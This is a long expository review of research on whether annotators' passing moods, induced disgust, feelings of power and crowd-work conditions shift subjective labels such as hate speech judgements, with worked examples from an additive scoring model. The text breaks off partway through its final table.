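# How annotators' moods and recent reading affect subjective labels

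## How a passing mood could enter a label

Annotators assign labels to items such as tweets, photographs or recorded sentences. Developers use these labels to train and test software, including the systems that screen social media for hate speech. Careful people would agree on the answers in some annotation tasks, but in a subjective classification task they can reasonably give different answers. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, describe a spectrum that runs from asking whether a picture contains a dog to asking for someone's favourite colour. Hate speech labelling lies somewhere between. Both personal experience and ambiguity in the comment or the instructions affect the judgement.

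An annotator's mood may also affect the label. Suppose a reply under a news story reads "Well, what did you expect from people like them?" An annotator who has slept well takes it for weary sarcasm and marks it as not offensive. Two weeks later, after a quarrel at home, the same annotator sees the comment again, hears contempt in it and marks it as offensive, though their idea of what counts as offensive has not changed.

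For a passing mood to change a label, some event has to put the annotator in that mood, the mood has to alter their judgement, and the judgement has to change enough for them to choose a different label. To matter for a dataset, the change also has to remain after several people's labels are combined. Most of the evidence covers only one of these steps at a time. The classic experiments described below concern the effect of mood on judgement, and many of them asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, which is very different from asking about offensive comments.

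Mood here means a diffuse good or bad feeling that lasts minutes to days and is not about any one object. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, notes that people are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. Psychologists call both kinds of feeling "affect", and Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, divide affect by its source. Integral affect is the feeling that the item itself provokes, such as disgust at a slur. Incidental affect comes from something else, such as a quarrel. An annotator can properly use integral affect, because the task is partly about a comment's power to offend. Incidental affect should not influence the label, but the annotator experiences both as a single feeling while labelling.

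### Four parts of a label

A simple additive model keeps the possible causes apart. Imagine that the annotator privately scores each comment from 0 to 10 and applies a cut-off:

score = item + annotator + occasion + shared shift

label = "offensive" if the score is 5 or more, otherwise "not offensive"

The item term is how offensive the comment seems to a typical annotator on an ordinary day. The annotator term is one person's stable strictness or leniency. The occasion term covers anything specific to that person at that moment, including mood, tiredness and lapses of attention, and it averages out to zero over many occasions. Occasion noise is this variation in one person's judgements of the same item, whatever the cause. A shared shift moves many annotators' judgements in the same direction at the same time, as alarming news might.

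If a bad mood adds 0.4 to the score, a comment at 4.8 rises to 5.2, crossing the 5.0 cutoff, and its label flips. A friendly greeting goes from 1.0 to 1.4 and a crude threat from 8.0 to 8.4, so both keep their labels. Only comments that would otherwise score between 4.6 and 5.0 change labels. If 60 comments in a batch of 1,000 fall in that range, the mood flips 60 labels.

Real annotators are less consistent than this, so the next table adds occasion noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the chance that an annotator of average strictness chooses "offensive".

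| Item term | Ordinary day | With an extra 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 4.0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4.8 | 34% | 66% |
| 8.0 | about 100% | about 100% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A small push matters near the cut-off and almost nowhere else.

In the model, mood shifts every item's rating by the same amount. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that the shift varies, and that incidental affect (feeling unrelated to the item) has the most influence when the item itself evokes a weak or mixed feeling. They found preliminary support in a study of charitable giving. Participants in a good mood gave more than those in a bad mood when the recipient was an unidentified victim, but not when the recipient had a name and a photograph. If annotation works the same way, mood is especially likely to change the label of a vague comment, because the comment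 lies near the cut-off and also evokes no clear feeling that could outweigh the mood.

A mood's effect on the finished dataset depends heavily on whether one annotator has it or many do. Askim and Knardahl (2021) write in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* that in questionnaires, moods that vary from person to person produce random error, while a mood common to a whole group can produce systematic error. If five annotators of average strictness vote on the earlier comment at 4.8, the majority chooses "offensive" about 23% of the time on an ordinary day and about 77% of the time with a shared shift of 0.4. Adding annotators makes this worse, because it averages out their individual moods but not the shared one. With 25 annotators and the same shift, the figure is about 95%.

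Askim and Knardahl also give a reason not to assume that mood has a large effect. They used pictures and music to put 67 employees into positive, neutral and negative moods in turn, and asked them about work, health and personality in each mood. Induced mood had some influence on the answers to only four of 20 questions. This result may not apply to annotators, though, because people know a good deal about their own jobs, while an annotator often knows nothing about a comment beyond its one line of text.

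### Feelings taken as information

The best-known account of how mood affects judgement is that people treat their feelings as evidence. People notice their feelings more readily than they notice where the feelings come from, and Schwarz argues that they take a feeling to be about whatever they are attending to. An annotator reading a comment would in effect ask "How do I feel about this?", mistake irritation from an earlier quarrel for a reaction to the comment, and give it a higher score, all without a conscious decision. This fails when the annotator recognises the real source ("I'm just in a foul mood"), because the feeling then loses its value as evidence and the annotator looks for other evidence.

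If this account is right, pointing people to another source for their mood should remove its effect on their judgments. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, had 61 undergraduates vividly describe a happy or a sad event in a small, odd room. They told some participants that the room tended to make people elated and others that it made people depressed. Sad participants who could blame the room rated their lives about as highly as participants who had undergone no mood induction. Sadness lowered ratings more than usual when participants had been told the room was elating. What participants were told about the room changed the effect of sad moods only, which Schwarz later attributed to happy people doing less of the analytic thinking needed to trace a feeling to its cause.

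In their other experiment, Schwarz and Clore interviewed 84 participants by telephone on sunny or rainy days. Schwarz and Strack (1988) report in *Evaluating one's life* that participants' ratings of their well-being on a ten-point scale differed by 2.1 points between sunny and rainy days when the caller did not mention the weather, and by 0.2 points when the caller asked about it first.

The weather result has not held up. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) compares it with two analyses that found essentially no effect of weather on life satisfaction, one of about 90,000 Australian survey answers and one of about a million American ones. He also notes that the original gap was larger than the gap between people who had recently married and people who had recently lost a spouse, which is implausible for an effect of rain. He does not conclude that the theory is wrong. The large surveys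 did not measure mood, and other work suggests that weather barely changes it, so weather may not change mood enough to affect the answers. Still, the 1983 figures can't be used to estimate how much a mood might change a label.

According to Schwarz, people rely more on their feelings when they are under time pressure, have little attention to spare, or lack motivation. Piece-rate annotation often creates these conditions. Expertise and other relevant information reduce this reliance, and good guidelines supply some of that information. Being aware of one's mood does not fully remove its influence. Someone who suspects a bias and has nothing else to go on will usually overcorrect, so an annotator who thinks "I'm probably being harsh today" may end up more lenient than usual.

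### Priming and the affect infusion model

A mood could also enter a label through memory. In affective priming, a judgement shifts toward the emotional tone of what came just before. Forgas, in *Affect and Thought*, gives the usual explanation, which is that memory links feelings to the ideas and events that once accompanied them. A bad feeling makes the unpleasant ideas and events linked to it easier to recall, and people then use these to interpret anything ambiguous. For instance, when asked to complete a word beginning "can-", people in a sad mood tend to choose "cancer" and people in a happy mood tend to choose "candy". Similarly, an annotator who has just read a lot of abusive text might think first of the hostile sense of "people like them".

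In *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas describes an experiment he ran with Bower and Krantz that comes fairly close to annotation. They filmed participants in conversation and, the next day, used hypnosis to put them in a good or a bad mood. The participants then watched the recording and noted each behaviour that struck them as skilled or unskilled. Those in a good mood noted more skilled behaviour, and those in a bad mood noted more unskilled behaviour, in the same footage. The participants were in effect labelling an ambiguous recording, but hypnosis influences mood much more strongly than an ordinary bad morning does, and they were partly judging themselves.

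Forgas combined the two routes in his affect infusion model, which ties the influence of mood to the way a person handles the task. He distinguishes four ways:

- *Direct access*: the person retrieves a ready-made answer, as an annotator might for a familiar slur. Mood has no influence.
- *Motivated processing*: a specific goal steers the search for an answer, such as matching the labels that the client expects. Mood has little influence.
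- *Heuristic processing*: the person takes a quick shortcut, and the current feeling may serve as the shortcut.
- *Substantive processing*: the person works the answer out at length, and ideas that the mood has primed get into the reasoning.

The annotation examples are illustrations and do not come from Forgas. His most surprising prediction is that, in substantive processing, thinking more can increase the influence of mood. In one of his experiments, participants formed impressions of typical characters, such as an ordinary medical student, and of odd ones, such as a medical student who was also a hippy. Mood had more effect on impressions of the odd characters, which took more thought to form.

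If mood works mainly as a shortcut, giving annotators more time should weaken its effect. If it works mainly through memory, extra time spent on a puzzling comment could strengthen the effect. Schwarz and Clore's room experiment favours the shortcut account, at least for life satisfaction. Describing a sad event should bring other sad memories to mind whatever people believe about the room, yet the effect disappeared when they blamed the room for their mood. Forgas replies that people use shortcuts for casual survey questions and are more likely to rely on memory when a task is new and complex. Annotators could judge a sarcastic comment from an unfamiliar online community by either route.

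Both authors also say that people tend to attend more closely to details when in a bad mood and rely more on general impressions when in a good one. A gloomy annotator might therefore be harsher on average and also read more carefully, and a count of "offensive" labels would not separate the two effects.

### Contrast, and a study of two rooms

In the examples so far, a bad feeling has made judgements more negative. It can also make them more positive through a contrast effect, in which a judgement shifts away from what came just before. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in a hot bath.

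In *Soccer, rooms, and the quality of your life*, Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987) shifted two ratings in opposite directions with one manipulation. Twenty-two female language students thought they were helping to develop a test of visual imagery. Some sat in a friendly office, and the others in a cramped, dirty laboratory that was hot, noisy and smelly, with flickering lights. All of them rated their lives in general and their own housing on a scale from 1 to 11. General well-being averaged above 9 in the pleasant room and 8.1 in the unpleasant one, as expected if mood carried over. Housing satisfaction moved the other way, averaging 7.4 in the pleasant room and 8.6 in the unpleasant one.

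Schwarz and Strack explain the split by how hard each question is. People can't judge their whole life in a few seconds, so they consult their mood. Housing is easier to judge by comparison, and next to a foul laboratory even a modest student room looks good. The companion study fits this explanation, since the results of two World Cup matches in 1982 affected German men's satisfaction with life in general but not with work or income. The room study had only 22 students, too few to give a good estimate of the size of either effect, but enough to show that the direction is not fixed.

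Reading a vicious threat may leave an annotator with a bad feeling that makes the next comment seem worse, or it may make a mild insult look harmless by comparison. Either would be an order effect, which is any change in an item's label caused by its place in the sequence. Researchers have looked for order effects in real batches of tweets. The two could also occur together and cancel out, so an average effect near zero does not prove that earlier items have no influence.

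### Agreement and correlated labels

Researchers usually judge the quality of labels by how often they match. Inter-annotator agreement compares different people's labels for the same item, while intra-annotator agreement compares the labels one person gives an item on separate occasions. People labeling hate speech do not always give the same answer twice. The simplest measure is percentage agreement. If two annotators give the same label to 90 of 100 comments, their agreement is 90%.

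That figure flatters tasks in which one label is rare, because two people who nearly always choose "not offensive" will often match by luck. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each of those two annotators marks 10 of the 100 comments as offensive, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

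Neither measure can detect a shared shift reliably. For the comment at 4.8 in the table, two annotators of average strictness agree about 55% of the time on an ordinary day. Under a shared shift of 0.4, they still agree about 55% of the time, but the more likely label changes from "not offensive" to "offensive".

Shared influences also reduce how much a pile of labels is worth. The design effect is the factor by which correlation among labels reduces the number of independent observations:

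design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of labels in a group, such as those from one sitting, and ρ is the average correlation between any two labels in the group. Twenty labels with a ρ of 0.05 have a design effect of 1.95, so they give about as much precision as ten independent labels. The formula accounts only for lost precision and doesn't correct labels that are all biased in the same direction.

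Stable traits and beliefs also affect labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues studied 109 annotators who labelled tweets for misogynistic hate speech, and found that political inclination, moral integrity, personality and sexist attitudes affected both how much the annotators tagged and how well they agreed with experts. Disagreement between two annotators is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a passing mood influenced either of them.

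## Judging offences after induced disgust, happiness or power

Psychologists have also changed how people feel and then asked them to judge other people's bad behaviour. This task resembles labelling a comment more than rating one's own life does. Most of these experiments induced disgust, physical discomfort or a feeling of power rather than an ordinary good or bad mood.

### A hand in ice water

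Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had 77 undergraduates judge twelve one-sentence descriptions of behaviour while holding a gloved hand in a container of liquid. The researchers randomly assigned each student lukewarm water, ice water at 10°C, or imitation vomit (made from soup, black beans and fried gluten) that they passed off as real. Four descriptions were of harmless acts, such as walking in the park, four were of moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, and four were of severe offences, such as murdering two people in their home. The students rated how wrong and how negative each act was from 0 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

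| Behaviour | Lukewarm water | Imitation vomit | Ice water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Moderate offence | 3.42 | 3.62 | 4.08 |
| Severe offence | 6.67 | 6.77 | 6.79 |

The liquid made a statistically significant difference only for the moderate offences, where it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings (partial η² = .09). Comments near an annotator's cut-off would behave the same way. But the effect came from the ice water, not from disgust. Ice water raised the ratings of moderate offences by 0.66 points over lukewarm water, while the vomit raised them by 0.20, which could easily be chance. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the ice water was the stronger experience. Students rated the discomfort of the ice water at 3.56 out of 7 and the disgust of the vomit at 2.96.

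The result for severe offences is partly due to the scale, because they already averaged 6.67 out of 7 with lukewarm water and had almost no room to rise. Their ratings also varied so little between people that the 0.12-point rise with ice water is nearly half a standard deviation, compared with about 0.7 standard deviations for moderate offences. Ice water may therefore have made murder seem worse too. This hardly matters for a binary label, since severe offences lie well past the cut-off.

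Olatunji and colleagues then ran a second experiment that is a better test of borderline cases, since all 20 of its offences were moderate. This time 61 students put a bare hand into the liquid, which made the vomit more disgusting. Neither the vomit nor the ice water significantly affected how wrong the offences seemed, and the vomit group's averages were slightly lower than the lukewarm group's. Students with a hand in vomit recommended harsher punishment for "impure" acts, such as urinating on a car door handle, than for other offences, and students with a hand in ice water did the reverse. But neither group's recommendations differed significantly from the lukewarm group's. The experiment did not reproduce the earlier 9% figure, though with about 20 students per liquid it could have missed a modest effect.

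### Power and offensive jokes

Knegtmans, van Dijk and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of social power on the evaluation of offensive jokes*, had 89 Dutch undergraduates write about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. The students then rated how offensive they found 21 jokes about disability, ethnicity or gender, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had recalled having power gave an average rating of 3.35, compared with 4.08 for those who had recalled being under someone else's power, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The group that recalled having power also found the jokes funnier and less inappropriate.

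A second experiment, with 164 students and 12 jokes, gave a weaker result. Recalling power again made the jokes seem less inappropriate (3.26 against 3.72), but it had no overall effect on how offensive they seemed. This may be partly because students rated how offensive every joke was to disabled people, to members of certain ethnic groups, and to men or women, so most ratings concerned a group that the joke did not target. Those ratings were close to the bottom of the scale whatever the student had recalled, which would dilute any overall difference. In ratings for the targeted group, power made a significant difference only for jokes about disability, which the powerful group rated at 4.39 and the powerless group at 4.94.

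Knegtmans and colleagues take this to mean that power matters more when a joke is more offensive. Power could equally matter more when a joke is borderline. The disability jokes were rated the most inappropriate, but their average of 4.19 was also the closest to the middle of the scale. The other two kinds averaged just over 3. Jokes that nearly everyone finds vile would separate the two explanations, but the set included none.

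Feeling powerful is a passing state but not a mood. Knegtmans and colleagues measured both in the second experiment and concluded that the writing task had changed only the feeling of power. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the two groups differed by 0.16 in felt power and 0.10 in mood on four-point scales. The mood difference was not significant, but it was not much smaller than the intended difference in power, so mood could have contributed a little to the results. There was also no neutral group, so the experiment cannot show whether feeling powerful made students more tolerant or feeling powerless made them less tolerant.

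Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to hate speech annotation, because the students rated how offensive short, hurtful texts were. None of the experiments described here put people in a good or bad mood and then had them rate insults, slurs or hateful comments.

### Happy music and moral norms

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews experiments in which students judged moral dilemmas after researchers had induced an emotion, or while they listened to music that induced one. Each dilemma came in several versions. In one version, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving a student a drug that will kill her, so a moral norm forbids acting. In another, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, so a norm requires acting. The researchers also varied whether acting would do more good than harm. A person who is sensitive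 to moral norms refuses to act when a norm forbids it and agrees to act when a norm requires it, whatever the wider consequences.

In two experiments with 248 American students altogether, those who heard happy music were less sensitive to moral norms than those who heard neutral music. Sad or angry music had no significant effect in four further experiments of about the same size, which suggests that bad moods don't simply have the opposite effect of good ones. But Chinese students became more sensitive to norms after writing about something that made them feel guilty, and less sensitive after writing about a situation that made them envious.

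These results make it harder to assume that a bad mood leads to harsher labels, because guilt, envy, sadness and anger are all bad moods but had different effects. The results are still weak grounds for predicting how annotators will label, since being less guided by norms in a dilemma about a virus is different from finding a slur less offensive.

The effects of power were just as inconsistent. When students recalled having or lacking power, the method used in the joke experiments, those who recalled having it were less sensitive to moral norms. When the researchers assigned students to play a supervisor or an intern, the supervisors were more sensitive. Gawronski and Ng conclude that feeling powerful and holding a powerful position can have opposite effects. The joke result may therefore depend on the writing task, and it would be risky to apply it to, for example, an annotator promoted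 to check other people's labels.

### Fifty experiments on disgust

By far the most experiments are on disgust, partly because a foul smell can cause it without anybody having done anything wrong, whereas anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has. If disgust from a smell makes a lie seem worse, the feeling itself appears to be responsible.

In 2005 Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word, and those people judged offences more harshly when the description contained the word. Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that a novelty "fart spray" had a similar effect. A filthy desk, a written memory of something disgusting and a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man searches a revolting toilet also made judgments harsher, but only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

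Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments of this kind, 19 of them unpublished. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (average after disgust − average without disgust) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

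| Experiments | Estimated d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Published only | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Unpublished only | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for publication bias | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

Small experiments give scattered estimates, and if researchers published all of them, the estimates would fall evenly on both sides of the average. Here, too many of the small published experiments lay on the high side. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a standard procedure that fills in the missing low results as mirror images of the high ones. It added ten imaginary experiments, and the effect disappeared. The procedure assumes that the lopsidedness comes from unpublished failures, so it would correct too much if small experiments had also used stronger methods, which is possible. But the real unpublished experiments also gave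 an estimate close to zero, and that estimate doesn't depend on the assumption.

Even 0.11 may be too high. Students seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the researcher, and viewers of the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the man in it. Either reaction could make later judgements harsher even if disgust had no effect. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper bound. It corresponds to about 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgements.

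One of their results also conflicts with the idea that disgust changes judgments only of borderline cases. In 13 experiments that included acts with no moral content, disgust made those acts seem more wrong (d = 0.21). Olatunji and colleagues had found no such effect on judgments of walking in the park. The evidence is weak because the estimate rests on few experiments and was, again, larger in published ones (0.33) than in unpublished ones (0.14). Still, it is a reason not to assume that disgust has no effect on labels for clearly harmless comments.

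### Bitter drinks and brief pictures

Landy and Goodwin found larger effects when the disgust came from a taste or a smell. Much of the evidence for taste came from one experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), who gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water before they judged six stories. People who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than those who had water (d = 1.09), an effect about ten times the average in the meta-analysis.

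Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 participants. Each laboratory registered its plan in advance and used the original stories, which included a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. On a scale from 0 to 100, average wrongness was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. In the main analysis, the bitter drink's differences from water and from the sweet drink were not distinguishable from zero, and both were incompatible with an effect beyond d = 0.3 in either direction. A second analysis, which adjusted for political orientation, found that judgments were significantly harsher after the bitter drink than after water, by about 3 points, but found no significant difference between the bitter and sweet drinks. If disgust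 were responsible, ratings after the sweet drink should have been similar to those after water.

In *Age and moral disgust*, Corradi, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) asked 235 online participants to judge 24 short stories of bad behaviour, such as a man laughing at a cancer patient's bald head. With each story the researchers flashed a disgusting, sad or neutral picture for 16 milliseconds, barely long enough to see. Half the participants read about young offenders and half about old ones. The disgusting pictures did not make judgements harsher. Relative to neutral pictures, they made judgements of old offenders milder than those of young ones, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

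This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. The confidence interval for disgusting pictures extended about a point in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable shift. Corradi and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they had felt disgusted. Their result is mainly evidence against the idea that briefly seeing something unpleasant reliably makes the next judgement harsher.

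### Weak inductions and sensitive people

Defenders of the disgust effect have replied that many experiments failed for reasons unrelated to the theory, the simplest being that the disgust was too weak. This explanation fits Olatunji's first experiment and perhaps the 16-millisecond pictures. It does not fit the literature as a whole, because most of the experiments in the meta-analysis had checked that people felt disgusted. It also does not fit the bitter drink, which Ghelfi's participants rated 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.4 for water.

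Schnall and colleagues have also argued that disgust can be too obvious to have an effect. They found no effect in a pilot study in which people plunged an arm into a gooey substance, and suggested that the participants had blamed the goo for their disgust and so discounted it. This explanation fits the experiment in which sad students could blame a strange room for their mood. It also makes the theory hard to test, because any failure to find an effect can be explained by saying the disgust was too faint or too noticeable, so a fair test has to measure separately how aware people were of their disgust.

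Ghelfi and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about. Among those who had not guessed, the average wrongness rating was 72.4 after the bitter drink and 67.9 after water, a gap of 4.5 points in the predicted direction. Among those who had at least partly guessed, the average was 3.6 points lower after the bitter drink than after water, but this difference was not significant. These results give some support to Schnall's argument, but among those who had not guessed, the average after the sweet drink was 72.2, practically the same as after the bitter one. People who drank the bitter drink were also more likely to become suspicious than people who drank water, so the groups were no longer strictly random once suspicious participants were removed.

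Awareness of a mood's source may still matter in annotation. A bad feeling is easier to trace to a bitter drink than to a poor night's sleep, so laboratory experiments could underestimate the effect of ordinary moods.

Another reply is that disgust affects only some people, such as those who attend closely to their bodies. Three of Schnall's original experiments showed this pattern. Johnson and colleagues tested this in a 2016 replication and, according to Ghelfi and colleagues, found no evidence that body awareness made a difference.

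People who are easily disgusted do judge more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral judgement. The effect of induced disgust in Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis is equivalent to a correlation of only 0.06. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) presents evidence that the link is not specific to disgust, because people who are sensitive to many other feelings also make more extreme judgements, both about morality and about other things. In the additive model of a label, this sensitivity belongs to the annotator term, so it is not evidence that an annotator's judgement changes from day to day.

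### How large an effect to expect

The average effect of a brief feeling unrelated to the item is probably a d between 0 and 0.1. Larger figures, such as the gap of three quarters of a standard deviation in the first joke experiment, come from small samples, which produce significant results only when the estimate happens to be large. With 25 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.57 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.11 would require about 1,300 people in each group.

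This range comes mostly from studies of disgust and stories about wrongdoing, so applying it to mood and hateful comments is an extrapolation. An ordinary mood could have a larger effect because it lasts longer and is harder to explain away, or a smaller one because it is milder than the disgust caused by a bitter drink.

If half of all annotators would mark a comment as offensive and their scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.11 standard deviations raises that share to about 54%. For a comment that only 10% would mark, the share rises to about 12%. Even a d of 0.3, which is above the range consistent with the bitter-drink replications, would raise the first comment's share only to 62%. The 0.4-point shift in the earlier invented example was much larger than 0.11 standard deviations. The two would be equal only if annotators' scores for the same comment had a standard deviation of about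 3.6 points on the ten-point scale.

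## Crowd workers' moods and the work they hand in

Annotators start work in whatever mood they happen to be in. Several researchers have measured the everyday moods of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where developers also recruit annotators. They tested whether those moods were linked to the work people handed in. Nearly all of these studies score the work as right or wrong, or as good or bad, but a subjective classification task has no answer key.

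### Six hundred workers and nine pictures

Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, recruited 600 workers on Mechanical Turk, which calls its small jobs "human intelligence tasks", or HITs. Before starting, each worker chose which of nine pictures of a cartoon character best matched their mood. Four pictures showed pleasant moods (cheerful, excited, relaxed and calm), four showed unpleasant ones (tense, irritated, sad and bored), and one was neutral. About 74% of the workers chose a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. The researchers left the few neutral workers out of the analysis.

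Each worker then did one of four tasks: looking up a shop's star rating on Google Maps, judging the overall sentiment of a shop review, typing out the letters in a distorted image, or naming the animal in a picture. Some workers used an ordinary web form, and others got their questions from a chat program that was either brisk and enthusiastic or slow and polite. Each of the twelve combinations of task and interface had 50 workers. Everyone had to complete five items and could do up to 45 more for a cent or two each. Quality was the share of a worker's answers that exactly matched the known correct answer.

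The study is best known for finding that workers in a pleasant mood produced work of over 20% higher quality. That figure is a difference in percentage points, and it comes from the task with the most favorable result, shop rating. In that task, workers in a pleasant mood got 68.2% of answers right with the brisk chat program, and workers in an unpleasant mood got 46.3%. With the polite program, the figures were 63.3% and 43.1%. Qiu and colleagues report no other significant difference in accuracy between the two moods.

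Workers in a bad mood got 76.1% right on the same task when they used a web form, more than workers in a good mood got with either chat program. The researchers suggest that people in a bad mood may dislike holding a conversation. If so, the results from the chat programs are weak evidence about annotators who click through a plain form.

The groups were also small. Only 23% of workers were in an unpleasant mood, or about eleven for each combination of task and chat program. The two differences have p-values of 0.031 and 0.033, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for all eight combinations. But if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce two such results in favour of good moods only about 2% of the time. Mood was probably associated with accuracy in this task, but the groups were too small to show how strongly.

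The sentiment task is the closest of the four to subjective labelling. The study found no significant gap in accuracy on that task, but with the polite chat program, workers in an unpleasant mood completed an average of 10.8 optional reviews, against 7.2 for those in a pleasant mood. Mood could therefore affect a dataset without changing anyone's judgement, because people in one mood may supply more of the labels. However, this was one significant result among many comparisons, and the other tasks did not show it.

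### Middle names and rejected work

Other studies of crowd workers disagree about whether mood is related to accuracy. In a 2019 study that used the same nine pictures, Zhuang and Gadiraju gave workers information-finding tasks. According to Qiu and colleagues, the study found that mood significantly affected how engaged workers were, but did not find the same effect on how well they performed. In the same year, Gadiraju and Demartini found that workers in pleasant moods did significantly better at finding information than those in unpleasant moods.

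Gadiraju and Demartini were mainly interested in how workers react when a client rejects their work, which can make them lose pay and reputation. Edixhoven, Qiu and colleagues (2021) followed this up with 460 workers in *Improving Reactions to Rejection in Crowdsourcing Through Self-Reflection*. They used only the hardest questions from the same set, which asked for the middle names of famous people. One question asked for the middle name of the Brian Smith who played ice hockey in 1972. Workers who got fewer than seven out of ten right learned that their work was unsatisfactory and that they could not go on to further paid questions.

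Of the 151 rejected workers in the analysis, 78% had started in a pleasant mood and only 20 in an unpleasant one, too few to test for any difference. At the end, everyone rated how they felt on a nine-point scale where 1 was happiest. Without any intervention, rejected workers averaged 4.78 and accepted workers 2.30. Another group of rejected workers, who had answered questions about their performance before learning the outcome, averaged 3.47.

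These results concern the first step in the chain, in which an event affects the annotator's mood. Rejection is routine on these sites and seems to leave people feeling distinctly worse, though the rejected workers had also done worse at the task, which may itself have discouraged them. Edixhoven and colleagues did not study the workers' next job, so nobody knows whether the feeling lasted long enough to affect it.

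The results also suggest that workers' performance on earlier tasks could explain a correlation between mood and accuracy. Workers in these studies reported their mood before the task, so their performance on that task can't have caused it, but their earlier performance could have. A skilled worker who has had nothing rejected all week may be cheerful and accurate, even if the cheerfulness doesn't improve the accuracy.

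### Feeling happy and being made happy

*Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* (2013) compares two ways for a client to get happy workers. The client can show workers something pleasant to make them happy, or select people who report being happy already. Across three experiments, workers primed to feel happy did better on creative tasks, while those who only reported feeling happy did worse.

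If happiness alone mattered, workers primed to feel happy and workers who reported being happy should have changed in the same direction. The two groups were formed differently. Researchers who prime workers can decide at random who sees the pleasant material, which spreads careful and careless people evenly between those who see it and those who don't. Workers who report being happy weren't assigned at random, so they may also differ from the rest in skill, effort, income or honesty.

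Suppose, as an invented example, that mood has no effect on accuracy, and that 100 careful workers get 90% of answers right while 100 careless ones get 50%. The table shows how large a gap this sorting can create if one group is more likely than the other to report being happy.

| Who reports being happy | Accuracy of "happy" workers | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 careful and 90 careless workers | 64% | 83% |
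| 90 careful and 50 careless workers | 76% | 57% |

The first row could arise if careless workers click on a smiling face without thinking, and the second if careful workers earn more and are happier as a result. In either case, mood causes none of the 19-point gap, which is about as large as the gap in the shop-rating task.

The opposite results may have other causes. Asking people about their mood makes them more aware of it, which can change the mood's effect, as the experiment in the odd little room suggested. A lasting cheerful temperament may also have different effects from a brief lift in mood. In the additive model of a label, temperament belongs to the annotator term and a brief lift to the occasion term. Both Qiu's and Edixhoven's teams let each worker take part only once, so their data cannot separate the two.

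Random assignment can show that a picture changed the work, but not that it did so by making people happy. Lewis, Dontcheva and Gerber, in *Affective Computational Priming and Creativity*, asked 240 Mechanical Turk workers to think of unusual uses for a brick or a quarter (the coin). Some workers saw a picture of a laughing baby, a hammer, or dead bodies after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, both beside the instructions and throughout the task. Others saw no picture. Design professionals and students who did not know which picture a worker had seen then rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5.

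| Picture | Uses for a brick | Uses for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Laughing baby | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Hammer | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Dead bodies | 2.85 | 2.71 |

The pictures of the baby and the dead bodies both led to more original ideas than the picture of the hammer. Perhaps any striking picture makes people more alert. The differences between the baby and hammer pictures are small, between a seventh and a fifth of a standard deviation. The significance tests also appear to treat every idea as an independent observation, although each worker supplied about eleven. Ideas from one person resemble each other, so the p-values overstate the evidence. In a second experiment, 27 people who were not crowd workers drew sketches on a tablet after seeing one of the same pictures or none. The picture of the dead bodies did not help, and the baby picture did no better than the hammer picture on originality.

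### Worse work and harsher work

Even a clean experiment on accuracy would not show which way mood shifts subjective labels, which is the main question. A worker who labels 80% of shop reviews correctly might be mistaking praise for complaint, complaint for praise, or some of each, and the accuracy score would be the same. For offensive comments, there is usually no correct answer against which to measure a shift.

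In the additive model, for example, a bad mood might make an annotator careless, doubling their occasion noise from 0.5 to 1.0 without making them harsher. Another mood might instead add 0.4 to every score and leave the noise unchanged.

| Item term | Ordinary day | Careless | Harsher by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| 6.0 | 98% | 84% | nearly 100% |

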